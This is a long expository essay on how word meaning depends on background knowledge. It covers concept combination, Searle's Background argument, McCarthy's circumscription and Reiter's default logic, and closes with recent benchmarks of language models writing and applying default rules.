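That concept can be as rich as psychologists want it to be. Young children connect death with not moving and have trouble applying the idea to plants. By about age ten, they have something like a small theory of death, on which only living things die, their bodies stop working, and the change is permanent. This theory determines which things count as dead, but it is not part of the grammar. Philosophers call its role metasemantic because it helps explain why a word has its meaning without being part of that meaning.

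Glanzberg develops his proposal mainly for verbs, but the same approach could apply to "pet bird". A person's concepts would determine which things are pets and which are birds, and the grammar would restrict the phrase to things that are both. The person could then learn more about cages without changing how the two words combine. This would explain why linguists can study grammar without studying prototypes, even though there is plenty of evidence that people associate words with prototypes.

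The approach works best when it is clear what falls under a concept. When it isn't, as with whether a carpet counts as furniture, Glanzberg suggests that the grammar could work with degrees of membership or that context could supply a cut-off. Natural kinds raise a different problem, because someone may wrongly think whales are fish. He suggests that the concept of a fish might itself cover whatever shares the underlying nature of fish, even if we don't know what that nature is.

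Glanzberg's theory also leaves the guppy and the cage unexplained. He says that how concepts combine is a separate problem from the one he is trying to solve. Jönsson and Hampton complain that a clean stage of composition followed by a messy stage of interpretation only moves the difficulty to the later stage. That is a fair complaint about a theory of how people understand phrases, but less fair to Glanzberg, who asks how the grammar can use words that people connect with such complicated concepts.

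Some modifiers create a problem even for the grammar. Del Pinal points out that words such as "fake", "typical" and "real" seem to operate on a noun's prototype. A fake gun isn't a gun, so it isn't in the overlap of fake things and guns. To know what counts as a fake gun, you need to know something about what guns look like and what people make them for. A formal theory can still give "fake" a rule that takes the meaning of "gun" and returns the set of fake guns. But if that meaning contains nothing about the appearance or purpose of guns, the rule gives the right set without explaining why those objects belong in it.

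### Making peeking obligatory

In the theories above, a word contributes something fixed to a phrase, whether a prototype, a store of information or a pointer. Gabora and Aerts hold instead that concepts are not fixed representations and take a definite form only in a context, which can be a situation or another concept, so working out what a concept means requires peeking beyond it. For example, "egg" is close to "sun" when someone orders eggs sunny side up, but not when they order them scrambled.

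They describe this with mathematics from quantum theory, which physicists developed partly to deal with measurements that change what they measure. Using it for concepts doesn't require anything quantum to happen in the brain. Their state-context-property model represents a concept by its possible states, the contexts that could affect it, and the properties it could have. It also includes the probability that a context will change one state into another, and the weight of each property in each state.

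In a made-up example for pet fish, "pet" might have a 50% chance of becoming "dog" and a 1% chance of becoming "guppy" without any particular context. In the context of "fish", the chance of "dog" would fall to zero and the chance of "guppy" might rise to 40%. Gabora and Aerts use such probabilities to measure how far apart concepts are in a given context, along with a second measure based on the weights of properties. A guppy can be far from "pet" in general but close to it in the context of "fish", whereas fuzzy logic gave the guppy only a single value as a pet.

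The mathematics is also supposed to allow a combined concept to have properties that neither of its parts has. If "pet" and "bird" each had ten possible states, a classical model of the combination would have 100 states, each pairing a state of "pet" with a state of "bird". Gabora and Aerts object that such a list cannot include anything new. In quantum theory, two particles can become entangled, so that their joint state cannot be described by giving a state for each particle. Similarly, a combined concept could have states that no pairing of its parts' states describes.

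But this doesn't explain why people think of a cage. The theorist still has to include "lives in a cage" among the possible properties and give it a high weight for pet birds. The same equations would work just as well with a high weight for "sleeps in a drawer". Gabora and Aerts accept that it may be impossible to predict exactly how world knowledge will affect every case, but they claim that a theory should at least have a natural place for it.

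Gabora and Aerts discuss the guppy as a case of judging membership, but the puzzle is about typicality, since nobody doubts that a guppy is both a pet and a fish. Chess does raise a question of membership, because people may accept it as a sport which is also a game while denying that it is a sport. A model that treats these as the same effect could fit both sets of data and still misdescribe one of them.

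### Is a place for knowledge the same as a prediction?

A theory can have a place for world knowledge without predicting its effects. If people believed that pet birds sleep in drawers, Hampton and Jönsson could attribute this to general knowledge, Del Pinal to later reasoning, and Gabora and Aerts to a different set of weights, all without revising their theories. Glanzberg would not need to explain the belief.

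That isn't necessarily a fault. Under Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, but the law doesn't specify what forces there are. It has a place for them, and when Newton combined it with a law of gravity, he could predict the motion of planets. The four theories could become more predictive in the same way if theorists added specific claims about which knowledge people use and when.

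Some have already begun to do this. These results would count against particular versions of the theories:

| | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Composite prototype model | The importance of properties for the parts doesn't help to predict their importance for the whole |
| Del Pinal | People verify spiked tyres for arctic bicycles as quickly as properties they remember |
| Glanzberg | The rules of grammar need information from inside the concept, as "fake gun" may suggest |
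| Gabora and Aerts | Probabilities chosen before seeing people's answers give the wrong answers |

The composite prototype model has the best record so far, because Hampton's data on pet birds, sports and games could have contradicted it and mostly didn't. But its successes concern properties that a combined concept inherits from the two original concepts. Its only explanation for other properties, such as a pet bird living in a cage, is that people may add something they remember or infer.

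Predicting that someone will mention a cage when describing a pet bird would require a model of what that particular person knows. Researchers could find out which pet birds the person has met and what they believe about keeping flying animals, and then predict the description before asking for it. Any of the four approaches could use such a model, but someone would first have to write down the relevant knowledge, and it is not obvious how much there is or whether all of it can be put into words.

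## Why did Searle hold that background knowledge cannot be written into meaning?

John Searle argued that nobody could finish writing down the knowledge behind the meaning of even a simple sentence. He used sentences everyone understands, such as "Bill cut the grass", so his argument doesn't depend on puzzles about combined concepts.

Most theories of meaning assume that a sentence's meaning determines its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. "I am English" is true if the speaker is English, so you also need to know who is speaking, but nothing else about the situation. Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, calls this the Determination View. Searle rejected it in his 1978 essay *Literal meaning*. He argued that literal meaning generally applies only relative to background assumptions, even when the speaker isn't using a metaphor or hinting at anything.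 He developed the argument in "The Background of Meaning" (1980), *Intentionality* (1983) and *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

### Cutting grass, cake and sand

Searle compares "Bill cut the grass" with "Sally cut the cake". In a passage that Recanati quotes, Searle asks what would count as obeying an order to do each. Someone told to cut the grass has not obeyed if they stab it with a knife, and neither has someone told to cut the cake if they run over it with a lawnmower. Yet Searle thinks that "cut" is literal and has the same meaning in both sentences.

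A natural reply is that "cut" has several meanings and the noun determines which one applies. Hampton suggests something similar for "open", which means one thing for a hand of cards and another for a person who talks freely about their feelings. People may learn these specialised meanings as part of learning the language. A dictionary could also list mowing and slicing as two meanings of "cut".

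Beyer, in *Meaning, Context, and Background*, uses a test from Searle to argue against this sort of reply. If a word is ambiguous, using it once for both meanings usually sounds odd, as in "the heron and the forklift were standing next to their favourite cranes". But "Bill opened the hand and the door" sounds fine, although opening a hand and opening a door are different kinds of action. The test isn't decisive, because "the book is heavy and badly argued" also sounds fine, even though "heavy" describes the object and "badly argued" describes the content.

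Searle's better answer keeps the words and changes the situation. Suppose a farm slices grass into strips and sells them to people who want a lawn in a hurry. An employee there who was told to cut the grass and mowed it would have done the wrong thing. The noun is "grass" both here and when someone is asked to mow a lawn, so it can't determine which kind of cutting is right.

If "cut" is ambiguous, the employee could use knowledge of the farm to choose a meaning, as hearers do with "crane", but only if the dictionary already contains the right one. Searle says that he wouldn't know what to do if someone told him to cut the sand, although he can imagine contexts in which he would. If a beach resort sold damp sand in blocks, new employees would soon understand the instruction, and it is hard to believe that they had stored a meaning for it in advance.

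These examples show that words and grammar alone don't determine what counts as cutting something, but not that the missing information is endless. A semanticist might need to add only one item, the local method of cutting, to the facts about who is speaking and when.

### A cat without gravity

Searle's example of "The cat is on the mat" is harder to explain by ambiguity. He imagines a cat and a mat touching in the usual way but floating in outer space, far from any gravitational field. Nothing there is up or down, so the cat seems to be no more on the mat than the mat is on the cat.

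Making gravity part of the meaning of "on" would fix the first case but fail in Searle's next one, where passengers strapped into a spaceship watch pairs of cats and mats drift past the window. From their seats, the cat is uppermost in some pairs and the mat in others. When the cat is uppermost, the passengers could truthfully say that the cat is on the mat, so "on" doesn't always require gravity.

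On its own, the floating cat might show only that "on" is vague. "Bald" is vague too, since it is unclear whether a man with a little hair is bald, but the word still clearly applies to many people. The spaceship is harder to explain this way, because whether the cat is on the mat depends on where the passengers are sitting. A semanticist could handle both cases by treating "on" somewhat like "here" and letting the context determine which direction counts as up. Searle would reply that this handles only one assumption, and that people also assume, for example, that no hidden wires are holding the cat just above the mat.

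### A steak in concrete

Searle's restaurant example suggests how many such assumptions there are. A customer says, "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." He assumes that the staff won't deliver the meal to his house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. He doesn't say any of this, but if the staff did any of these things, they wouldn't have carried out his order. Searle insists that the order is completely literal and that the customer isn't hinting at anything.

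The customer could ask more explicitly for an edible steak, on a plate, at his table. A waiter who wanted to be difficult could still bring it next year, or glue the plate to the underside of the table.

Beyer quotes a similar example that uses a statement. Someone who hears "Sally gave John the key, and he opened the door" will assume that John put the key in the lock and turned it. According to Searle, the literal meaning doesn't rule out that John swallowed both the door and the key and moved the key into the lock by contracting his gut.

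These examples are good evidence that people rely on many assumptions, but weaker evidence about what sentences mean. The waiter could protest that he did bring a steak, and that may not be false. Perhaps the customer wanted more than his words required. This defence is less convincing for the cat in space, where it is hard to say what literal fact would make the sentence true.

### The argument step by step

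Put together, the examples support the following argument:

1. A sentence has definite truth conditions only against certain assumptions. If these change, the truth conditions can change while the meaning of the sentence stays the same.
2. There is no definite number of these assumptions.
3. Stating an assumption takes more words, and people need further assumptions to interpret those words.
4. So nobody can complete a list of the assumptions and add it to the meaning of the sentence.
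5. So the meaning of a sentence doesn't determine its truth conditions, even together with facts about who is speaking, when and where.

The restaurant example illustrates the third step. If the customer adds "on a plate", he relies on what people normally count as being on something, which is the same problem as in the cat example.

Beyer gives a more elaborate example. Imagine people who have only ever seen apples that are completely green or completely red, because theirs change colour instantly when they ripen. If you showed them a partly red apple and asked whether it was red, they wouldn't know what to say. You might try to state the assumption they lack, that apples can be red to different degrees. But then you would have to say how many degrees matter, and people who knew exactly three colours of apple might use "red" differently again.

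In other words, the waiter obeys the order if he brings a steak, other things being equal. Philosophers call this qualification a ceteris paribus clause, though Searle's own term in stating the argument is "background assumptions". His Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus used the phrase "ceteris paribus" for a similar claim in the late 1970s. Dreyfus argued that everyday rules hold only if everything else is equal, and that nobody can fully spell out what this means without a regress. This leaves open whether a formal system could use such a clause without listing the exceptions, as default logics try to do.

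### Could finite rules be enough?

The second step doesn't prove much by itself, because finite rules can cover infinitely many cases. Nobody could list every possible multiplication, but children learn a procedure that works for all of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of compositionality that requires only a procedure for working out the meaning of any expression in a finite number of steps. A theorist could treat background assumptions the same way, replacing separate rules against concrete, plaster and wax with a single rule that waiters must serve food in a form people can eat.

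Searle could answer with the third step. The new rule depends on what counts as a form that people can eat, and a waiter who threw the steak on the floor might claim to have followed it.

But that answer has a gap, because even if stating an assumption always requires others, they might not always be new. "On a plate" led back to gravity, which had already come up in the cat example. If the assumptions eventually led back to each other, there could be a finite set of them, just as a dictionary can define all its words using other words it contains. No definition would be missing, although someone who knew none of the words couldn't learn the language from that dictionary.

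Searle's examples make it very plausible that a critic can find another unstated assumption after each attempt to list them all. They don't prove that this would go on forever, but nobody has shown that a finite list would be enough, so the argument still gives theorists good reason to doubt that they can write the Background into a sentence's meaning.

### Do sentences have thinner truth conditions?

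Minimalists reject the first step. They think a sentence has truth conditions without the Background, but that these are much less specific than what speakers usually have in mind.

Beyer discusses the version that the philosopher Emma Borg defends and applies to Searle's sentence "John cut the sun". According to Borg, anyone who understands the words and how they fit together knows that the sentence is true if John stands in the cutting relation to the sun. The sentence is false if nothing John does physically affects the sun, and true if he somehow severs its mass. Some cases in between may be unclear, as they are for many sentences.

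Borg also distinguishes knowing a truth condition from knowing how to find out whether something meets it. The people with only two kinds of apple know that "This is red" is true if the apple is red, but they have no way to decide whether a partly red apple counts as red.

Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore defended a similar view in 2005. They hold that only a small group of words, such as "I", "she" and "now", contribute different things in different contexts. A speaker can use one sentence to assert many things, but most of these aren't part of what the sentence means. A minimalist can therefore say that the waiter did what the sentence literally required, even though he didn't do what the customer asked for.

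Beyer objects that if John caused an explosion that split the sun in two, he still wouldn't have cut it, because cutting requires something like a sharp edge. But the objection partly supports Borg. If we can tell that blowing up the sun isn't cutting it, we know of a situation in which "John cut the sun" would be false, even though nobody knows how to cut the sun in practice.

His other objection is more serious. Opening a hand is a bodily movement, while opening a door is something people do by moving their bodies, so it isn't obvious that "open" stands for a single kind of action in both cases. Borg could say that it stands for opening, whatever that involves. But then the theory would imply only that "Bill opened the door" is true if Bill opened the door. That is correct, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether Bill had opened the door if he had taken it off its hinges.

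Minimalists can accept this, because they don't expect a theory of meaning to settle such questions. They protect formal theories from Searle's examples by giving those theories less to explain. A theory of how people use sentences must then explain what counts as cutting the grass on a turf farm, and it will have to deal with the Background.

### Explaining why context matters

Contextualists agree with Searle that the meaning of a sentence doesn't determine its truth conditions. In a well-known example by Charles Travis, a woman named Pia paints the reddish leaves of her maple tree green. She admires the result and says, truly, that the leaves are green. Then a botanist asks her for green leaves to study their chemistry, and she says the same thing about the same leaves, but this time it is false. Travis concludes that a sentence is true or false only as someone uses it on a particular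 occasion.

Other colour words work the same way, as Beyer illustrates with a list by Ran Lahav. A table can be red because someone painted it, but a red bird may still be a red bird after someone paints it white. An apple only has to be red on the outside, whereas a watermelon has to be red on the inside.

Searle's essay offers little explanation for this. In his review for the London Review of Books, McDowell described it as at best a preliminary to an account of literal meaning, since it aims to demolish the idea that such meaning is independent of context. If "cut" means the same thing in the garden and on the turf farm, an account of literal meaning still has to say what it means.

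Recanati proposes that a word's meaning is a collection of situations. A child hears people use a word in particular situations, tries it in others and learns from their corrections. The child ends up with a stock of situations in which everyone agrees that the word applies. To decide whether it applies in a new situation, the child judges whether that situation is similar enough to the ones in the collection, without relying on a fixed definition.

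This would explain why nobody thinks to mention gravity. It was present in every situation in which people learned to use "on", so it never helped them decide whether one thing was on another. Without gravity, a situation differs from the familiar ones in something people had always taken for granted, and they become unsure whether "on" applies.

It would also explain why the truth conditions change, because what counts as similar depends on what people are comparing. Recanati cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found that people considered Austria more like Sweden than Hungary when Poland was also on the list, but more like Hungary when Norway was on it instead. Similarly, a plastic lemon might count as a lemon for someone arranging a shop window but not for someone making lemonade.

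Recanati's proposal resembles the exemplar view of concepts, and it gives a good reason to accept most of Searle's argument. Any real situation has indefinitely many features, so a list of the features that matter will always leave some out, but people can compare two situations without making a list. However, the proposal doesn't predict which similarities will matter. Recanati says that this depends on the full situation in which someone is speaking, not just on a fixed set of facts about the context. He therefore explains why meaning depends on context but doesn't give semanticists a way to calculate what a sentence will mean in a new context.

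### Is the Background made of beliefs or abilities?

On the argument so far, the Background could simply be a very large number of beliefs. In his later work, Searle also claimed that it consists of abilities and know-how, which don't represent anything. Beyer quotes him as saying that representation "only succeeds given a set of nonrepresentational capacities". For example, people put cups on tables without ever thinking that tables are solid. They take it for granted in the way they act.

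Searle supports this claim with another regress argument, based on an example from Wittgenstein. A picture of a man walking up a slope could equally show him sliding down it backwards. Adding an arrow might help, but someone could misread the arrow too. Recanati explains that, for Searle, adding another representation only postpones the problem. At some point, people must be able to use a representation without interpreting it through another one.

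Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in 1895. If someone accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion, adding the rule of inference as another premise doesn't help, because the person can refuse to apply that too. People have to be able to draw the conclusion without being given another premise.

This is a convincing argument that a mind can't consist only of stored statements, but it doesn't show that nobody can describe the rest. A pocket calculator adds numbers without consulting instructions on how to read its instructions, because its circuits are built to add. In that sense, it has an ability that it doesn't represent, but an engineer could write down exactly how it works. Human abilities may be much harder to describe, but the regress doesn't show that either. So even if the Background consists of abilities, as Searle claims, that doesn't prove that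 nobody can write it down. An unfinishable list wouldn't show that the Background consists of abilities, since people could also have endlessly many ordinary beliefs.

It is also unclear whether abilities stop the regress. Some readers of Wittgenstein think that a regress of rules shows that taking part in a practice is more basic than following a rule. McCullagh (2002) argues in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices* that if there is a regress of rules, there is also a regress of practices. Searle's Background faces a similar difficulty. An experienced waiter who takes a job on a space station could strap a plate to the table or hand out steak in a pouch, and either might count as serving food as he always has. His practice on Earth doesn't settle which is right, any more than a written rule would. Searle could say that a skilled waiter would just know what to do, but Searle would still have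 to explain what makes it right.

### Do thoughts need a Background too?

Searle extended his claim from sentences to thoughts, perceptions and intentions, which helped him address an apparent contradiction. In *Speech Acts* (1969), he had defended the principle that "whatever can be meant can be said". That principle seems false if nobody can put all the assumptions behind a sentence into words, but Searle denied any conflict.

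Recanati considers several ways to make sense of this. One is that a speaker can state any particular assumption but not all of them at once. Another, which he thinks Searle may have had in mind, is that beliefs depend on the Background just as sentences do. "The cat is on the mat" could then express exactly what the speaker believes, because the sentence and the belief leave the same things open.

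Recanati thinks this fails because the examples don't work for thoughts. The sentence "Cut the grass" means the same thing in a garden and on a turf farm, but it gives a different order in each place, to mow the grass in the garden and to slice it on the farm. Searle could vary a sentence's truth conditions while keeping its meaning constant, but a belief has no content that stays constant in this way, because changing what would make it true makes it a different belief.

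Searle also points out, surely correctly, that a prehistoric hunter couldn't have wanted to run for president of the United States, even if his brain had been in exactly the same state as Jimmy Carter's was when Carter wanted to. But Recanati observes that a brain state is more like the marks of a written sentence, which could have meant something else, than like the sentence's meaning. The example shows that people can have certain thoughts only in certain surroundings, not that a thought leaves its own truth conditions open once someone has it.

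Beyer proposes a weaker version of the Background hypothesis, in which not every speaker needs the relevant know-how. He adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between "producers" and "consumers" of names. Producers know the person a name refers to and can recognise them, while consumers have only picked up the name from others. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can learn from a gardener that there is an elm in the park and tell a friend. Only the gardener needs to be able to recognise elms.

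On this view, a sentence has definite truth conditions if enough people in the community have or once had the right know-how and the speaker is suitably connected to them. "Bill opened the sun" has none, because nobody has ever known what opening the sun would involve. Beyer thinks formal semantics can study what consumers know, since they can grasp a sentence's truth conditions without being able to check whether it is true.

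This fits how people use many words they only partly understand, and it would mean that a theory of what ordinary speakers know doesn't have to describe everything experts can do. But Beyer accepts that even consumers need a background of social practices, including practices of using language. The friend who hears about the elm needs to know how to rely on what someone else says, even without being able to recognise an elm.

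## Can a formal system reason about what holds "other things being equal"?

Searle's argument is a problem for anyone who tries to list every assumption behind a sentence. Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to give machines common sense. Around 1980, some of them stopped trying to list every assumption and developed logics in which a rule holds unless something interferes, and no one has to state in advance what might interfere.

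Turning the key starts a car, but not if the battery is flat, the tank is empty or a potato is blocking the exhaust pipe. In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy called the difficulty of listing all such conditions the qualification problem. His own example is crossing a river in a rowboat, which needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to use because someone has to check it, and people can still think of more conditions to add.

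McCarthy also imagines giving someone the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that seats two. The person suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter. After hearing the correct solution, the person objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. The puzzle neither mentions nor excludes bridges and monsters, so the solution can't follow from it by ordinary logic.

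Ordinary logic is also monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If "Tweety flies" followed from "Tweety is a bird", it would still follow after you learned that Tweety was a penguin. People often withdraw conclusions like this, so McCarthy and others set out to build nonmonotonic logics.

### Assuming as few exceptions as possible

McCarthy's method, circumscription, uses a catch-all term for whatever might interfere, such as "abnormal" (Ab):

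Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x)

In words, any bird that isn't abnormal flies. On its own, this rule is almost empty. McCarthy compares a similar rule to the claim that people can use a tool for its intended purpose unless they can't. So he also assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow.

Suppose that the facts are these:

- Bird(Tweety)
- Penguin(x) → Bird(x)
- Penguin(x) → Ab(x)
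- Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)

The facts allow Tweety to be a penguin, or abnormal for some other reason. But they can also all be true when nothing is abnormal, so circumscription discards every possibility in which something is abnormal. Tweety is then a normal bird, and the rule implies that he flies.

If we add Penguin(Tweety), the facts can no longer all be true unless Tweety is abnormal. The rule about normal birds then doesn't apply to him, and the last fact on the list implies that he doesn't fly. The earlier conclusion no longer follows, even though all the earlier facts remain.

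The general formula compares "abnormal" with other conditions that might replace it. If A(Ab) stands for all the facts, and A(Φ) for the same facts with some condition Φ in place of "abnormal", then:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → Ab(x))] → ∀x(Ab(x) → Φ(x))

In other words, if Φ covers only abnormal things, and the facts would still hold with Φ in place of "abnormal", then nothing else is abnormal. For example, if the facts mention ostriches, penguins and dead birds as exceptions, Φ can be "is an ostrich, a penguin or dead", so only those things are abnormal.

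In *A Bird Can Fly*, McCarthy (1982) worked through this example in reply to Marvin Minsky, who had argued that logic was unsuitable for common sense because anyone can think of more birds that don't fly. McCarthy found that if the set of flying things stays fixed while the set of abnormal things shrinks, every bird that doesn't fly has to count as abnormal, and one can conclude only that birds fly unless they don't. He solved this by letting both sets vary. Someone therefore has to decide what may vary, and he didn't yet have a general rule for that.

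Adding a new exception, such as birds with clipped wings, takes only one more sentence, and it affects Tweety only if there is evidence that his wings are clipped. Exceptions can have exceptions too. McCarthy notes that an ostrich might fly if gravity were low enough and the air dense enough, so strictly an ostrich can't fly unless something unusual enables it to. Circumscription assumes that there is no such thing unless the facts include one, so the rule about ostriches still works. People can therefore use a rule without reaching the end of Searle's regress, because the chain of qualifications goes no further than the available information.

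### Concluding what is consistent

Raymond Reiter's default logic, also from 1980, adds new rules of inference instead:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

This means that if you believe x is a bird, and it is consistent with your beliefs that x flies, you may conclude that x flies.

A default's conclusion must be consistent with everything you end up believing, including the conclusions of other defaults. That sounds circular, because you would need to know your final beliefs to work them out. In effect, the definition in the University of Groningen's *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* has you guess the final set of beliefs and then check it. You start from the facts, add everything that follows from them, and apply every default that the guess doesn't contradict. If the result is exactly the set you guessed, that set is called an extension.

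Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. A guess that includes "Tweety flies" passes, because the default supplies that sentence. A guess that includes neither "Tweety flies" nor "Tweety doesn't fly" fails, because the default would add "Tweety flies". A guess that includes "Tweety doesn't fly" also fails, because it blocks the default and nothing supplies "Tweety doesn't fly". Tweety therefore flies in the only extension.

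Once you learn that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguins fly, "Tweety doesn't fly" follows by ordinary deduction. Any successful guess has to include this conclusion, which blocks the default. Tweety therefore doesn't fly in the only extension that remains.

### Conflicting defaults

Tweety's case is easy because "no penguins fly" has no exceptions here. If that rule were only a default, Reiter's logic would produce one extension in which Tweety flies and another in which he doesn't. People would apply the penguin rule because it is more specific, so some theorists have added priorities between defaults.

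Specificity doesn't resolve the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, accept a conclusion only if it is in every extension. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension but not in the other, so they can't conclude whether he was one.

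McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*, argues that this is the right result. From the same facts, a program could still conclude that Nixon was conservative, if Republicans normally are, and that he would affirm rather than swear an oath, if Quakers normally do. A person who knew nothing else about Nixon would also be wise to withhold judgement about whether he was a pacifist.

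### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott found a more damaging example, in which these logics give no answer even though people have no doubt what happens. It concerns the frame problem, which is how to express, without a separate rule for every fact and event, that most facts stay the same when something happens. McCarthy had proposed the default that a fact true before an event is still true afterwards, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

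In the example, a man is alive when someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. According to the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded. Shooting a loaded gun kills the man, so his being alive is abnormal with respect to that event. The axioms don't mention any effects of waiting. The man should die, but there are two ways to make all of this true with only one abnormality:

| | Expected | Unexpected |
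|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| What doesn't persist | his being alive | the gun's being loaded |

In the unexpected version, the gun becomes unloaded for no reason. Circumscription can't rule this version out, because at least one abnormality has to occur anyway and this version contains only one. Default logic has the same problem, because it produces an extension for each version.

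Attempts to solve the qualification problem can go wrong in the same way. In an example from *Reasoning about Action* (2011), someone puts a potato in a car's exhaust pipe and then tries to start the car. The car shouldn't start, but a program could equally infer that the attempt to insert the potato failed and the car starts normally.

### Repairs

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the version of events in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded during the wait, and the man dies. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to express this preference. Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference was now the real theory, and that the logic was only a restatement of it. They also pointed out that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

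Preferring late abnormalities can also give strange results when people reason backwards. If you park your car in the morning and find it missing in the evening, the preference implies that someone took it just before you came back.

McCarthy agreed that the shooting problem was important but was surprised that Hanks and McDermott drew such general conclusions from so little evidence. He thought better axioms might solve it, such as ones that treat causes as things in their own right. To show that logic couldn't work, Hanks and McDermott would have to find a general property of the reasoning that no logic-based system has.

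Other repairs don't depend on lateness. Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, propose that whether a situation is abnormal shouldn't depend on how it came about. They apply this to the shooting and to a toy-blocks example of the qualification problem. *Reasoning about Action* solves the potato problem by distinguishing failures that have a cause from those that don't. The potato causes the car's failure to start, but nothing causes the potato's failure to go in.

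These repairs show that the shooting problem does not rule out the use of defaults in formal systems. But they also show that a theorist can't just assume as few exceptions as possible and must also specify which exceptions are more reasonable than others.

### The cost of checking

To apply a default safely, a program has to check that nothing it knows implies an exception. In full first-order logic, no procedure can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Simpler languages avoid that problem, but the check can still be very slow.

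In 1992, Georg Gottlob showed that deciding whether a conclusion is in every extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete for default logic with sentences built only from words like "and", "or" and "not", as Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues report in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (2008). Computer scientists believe that problems like this would remain hard even for a machine that could instantly check whether any set of sentences was consistent. *Transforming Prioritized Defaults and Specificity into Parallel Defaults* (2013) reports that circumscription has the same worst-case complexity. Adding priorities doesn't increase the complexity of two versions of default logic analysed in *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011).

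These results concern the worst case, and theorists can reduce the computation needed by restricting the language or accepting approximate answers. Beyersdorff and colleagues show that some of the problems become easy when the language has fewer logical connectives. But a restricted language may be unable to express some of what people know, and an approximate check may miss an exception.

### Probabilities and explanations

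Probabilities handle the penguin case without any special logic. The probability that Tweety flies could be 0.9 given that he is a bird and 0 given that he is a penguin. But McCarthy argues that people think of the normal situation before they consider sea monsters at all, let alone how likely they are. Defaults also don't always match frequencies. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false even though most Canadians are.

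Another approach is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, you see wet streets and infer that it has been raining. You might change your mind if you then saw a street-cleaning lorry. Jerry Hobbs and his colleagues applied abduction to language in 1993, and *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) counts their work among the classic logical accounts. On their theory, a hearer interprets a sentence by finding the minimal assumptions that would explain why it is true. To understand "lube-oil alarm", for example, the hearer might assume that the alarm goes off when the oil pressure drops.

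Hobbs and his colleagues put facts about words and facts about the world into the same stock of axioms, so they don't need a boundary between dictionary and encyclopedia. Some of their axioms include an "et cetera" condition, which works much like "not abnormal". A program can never prove this condition, but it can assume it at a penalty. The program can therefore use world knowledge to interpret a phrase, but only if someone has supplied the knowledge and set the penalties.

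### Who writes the rules?

For decades, experts had to write defaults and exceptions by hand. By 2026, language models could do much of this. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had five models translate problems into answer set programming, a logic in which "not" can mean "there is no evidence that". A separate program worked out what followed from the translations, and the models used its output to correct them.

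The problems included questions about whether a conclusion held in every possible outcome, much like asking whether it is in every extension. The models averaged 59% on these questions alone and 90.5% with the logic program. On another test, in which the problems stated which rule took priority, the logic program didn't help: the models averaged 82.4% with it and 84.7% without it. These results suggest that formal methods are still useful when several defaults interact.

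Writing a good definition of "abnormal" seems to be harder. Batzoglou gave 11 models sets of small imaginary worlds in which some objects broke a default rule. The models had to write one definition of "abnormal" that accounted for the exceptions in all the worlds. A definition that called everything abnormal would always succeed, so Batzoglou also counted how many exceptions each definition allowed.

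Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working definitions for 99% of the sets, but only 62% of its definitions also worked for new worlds of the same kind. GPT-5.4 came closest to the smallest possible number of exceptions, but its definitions were very long, and their success rate fell from 85% to 25% on new worlds. It often described the exceptions it had seen without finding a rule that would identify new ones. Since the worlds were abstract, these results don't show how well the models would recognise exceptions in everyday life.

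Language models don't always distinguish defaults from universal rules, either. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on patterns such as "Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies". The best model scored over 96% across 15 uncontroversial patterns. On the Tweety pattern, the models averaged about 80% when asked whether the conclusion was a reasonable default, but only 25% when asked whether it followed deductively, which it doesn't. Many of the models apparently treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly".

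*ProRAC* (2025) connects some of language models' errors about actions to the qualification problem. The models sometimes added invented conditions and so labelled a possible action impossible. More recent models are much better at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. But such tasks state the conditions for each action, so they don't test whether a model can recognise an exception that nobody has mentioned.

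### Is "other things being equal" false or empty?

Philosophers of science have a more basic worry about defaults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents it as a dilemma, which Marc Lange traced to Carl Hempel. "Birds can fly" is false if it means that all birds can fly. If it means that birds can fly unless something prevents them, it seems to mean only that birds can fly unless they can't, which is true but empty. Listing the exceptions only brings back the qualification problem. Earman and Roberts (1999), for example, see little hope of finitely describing everything that might stop higher demand from raising prices.

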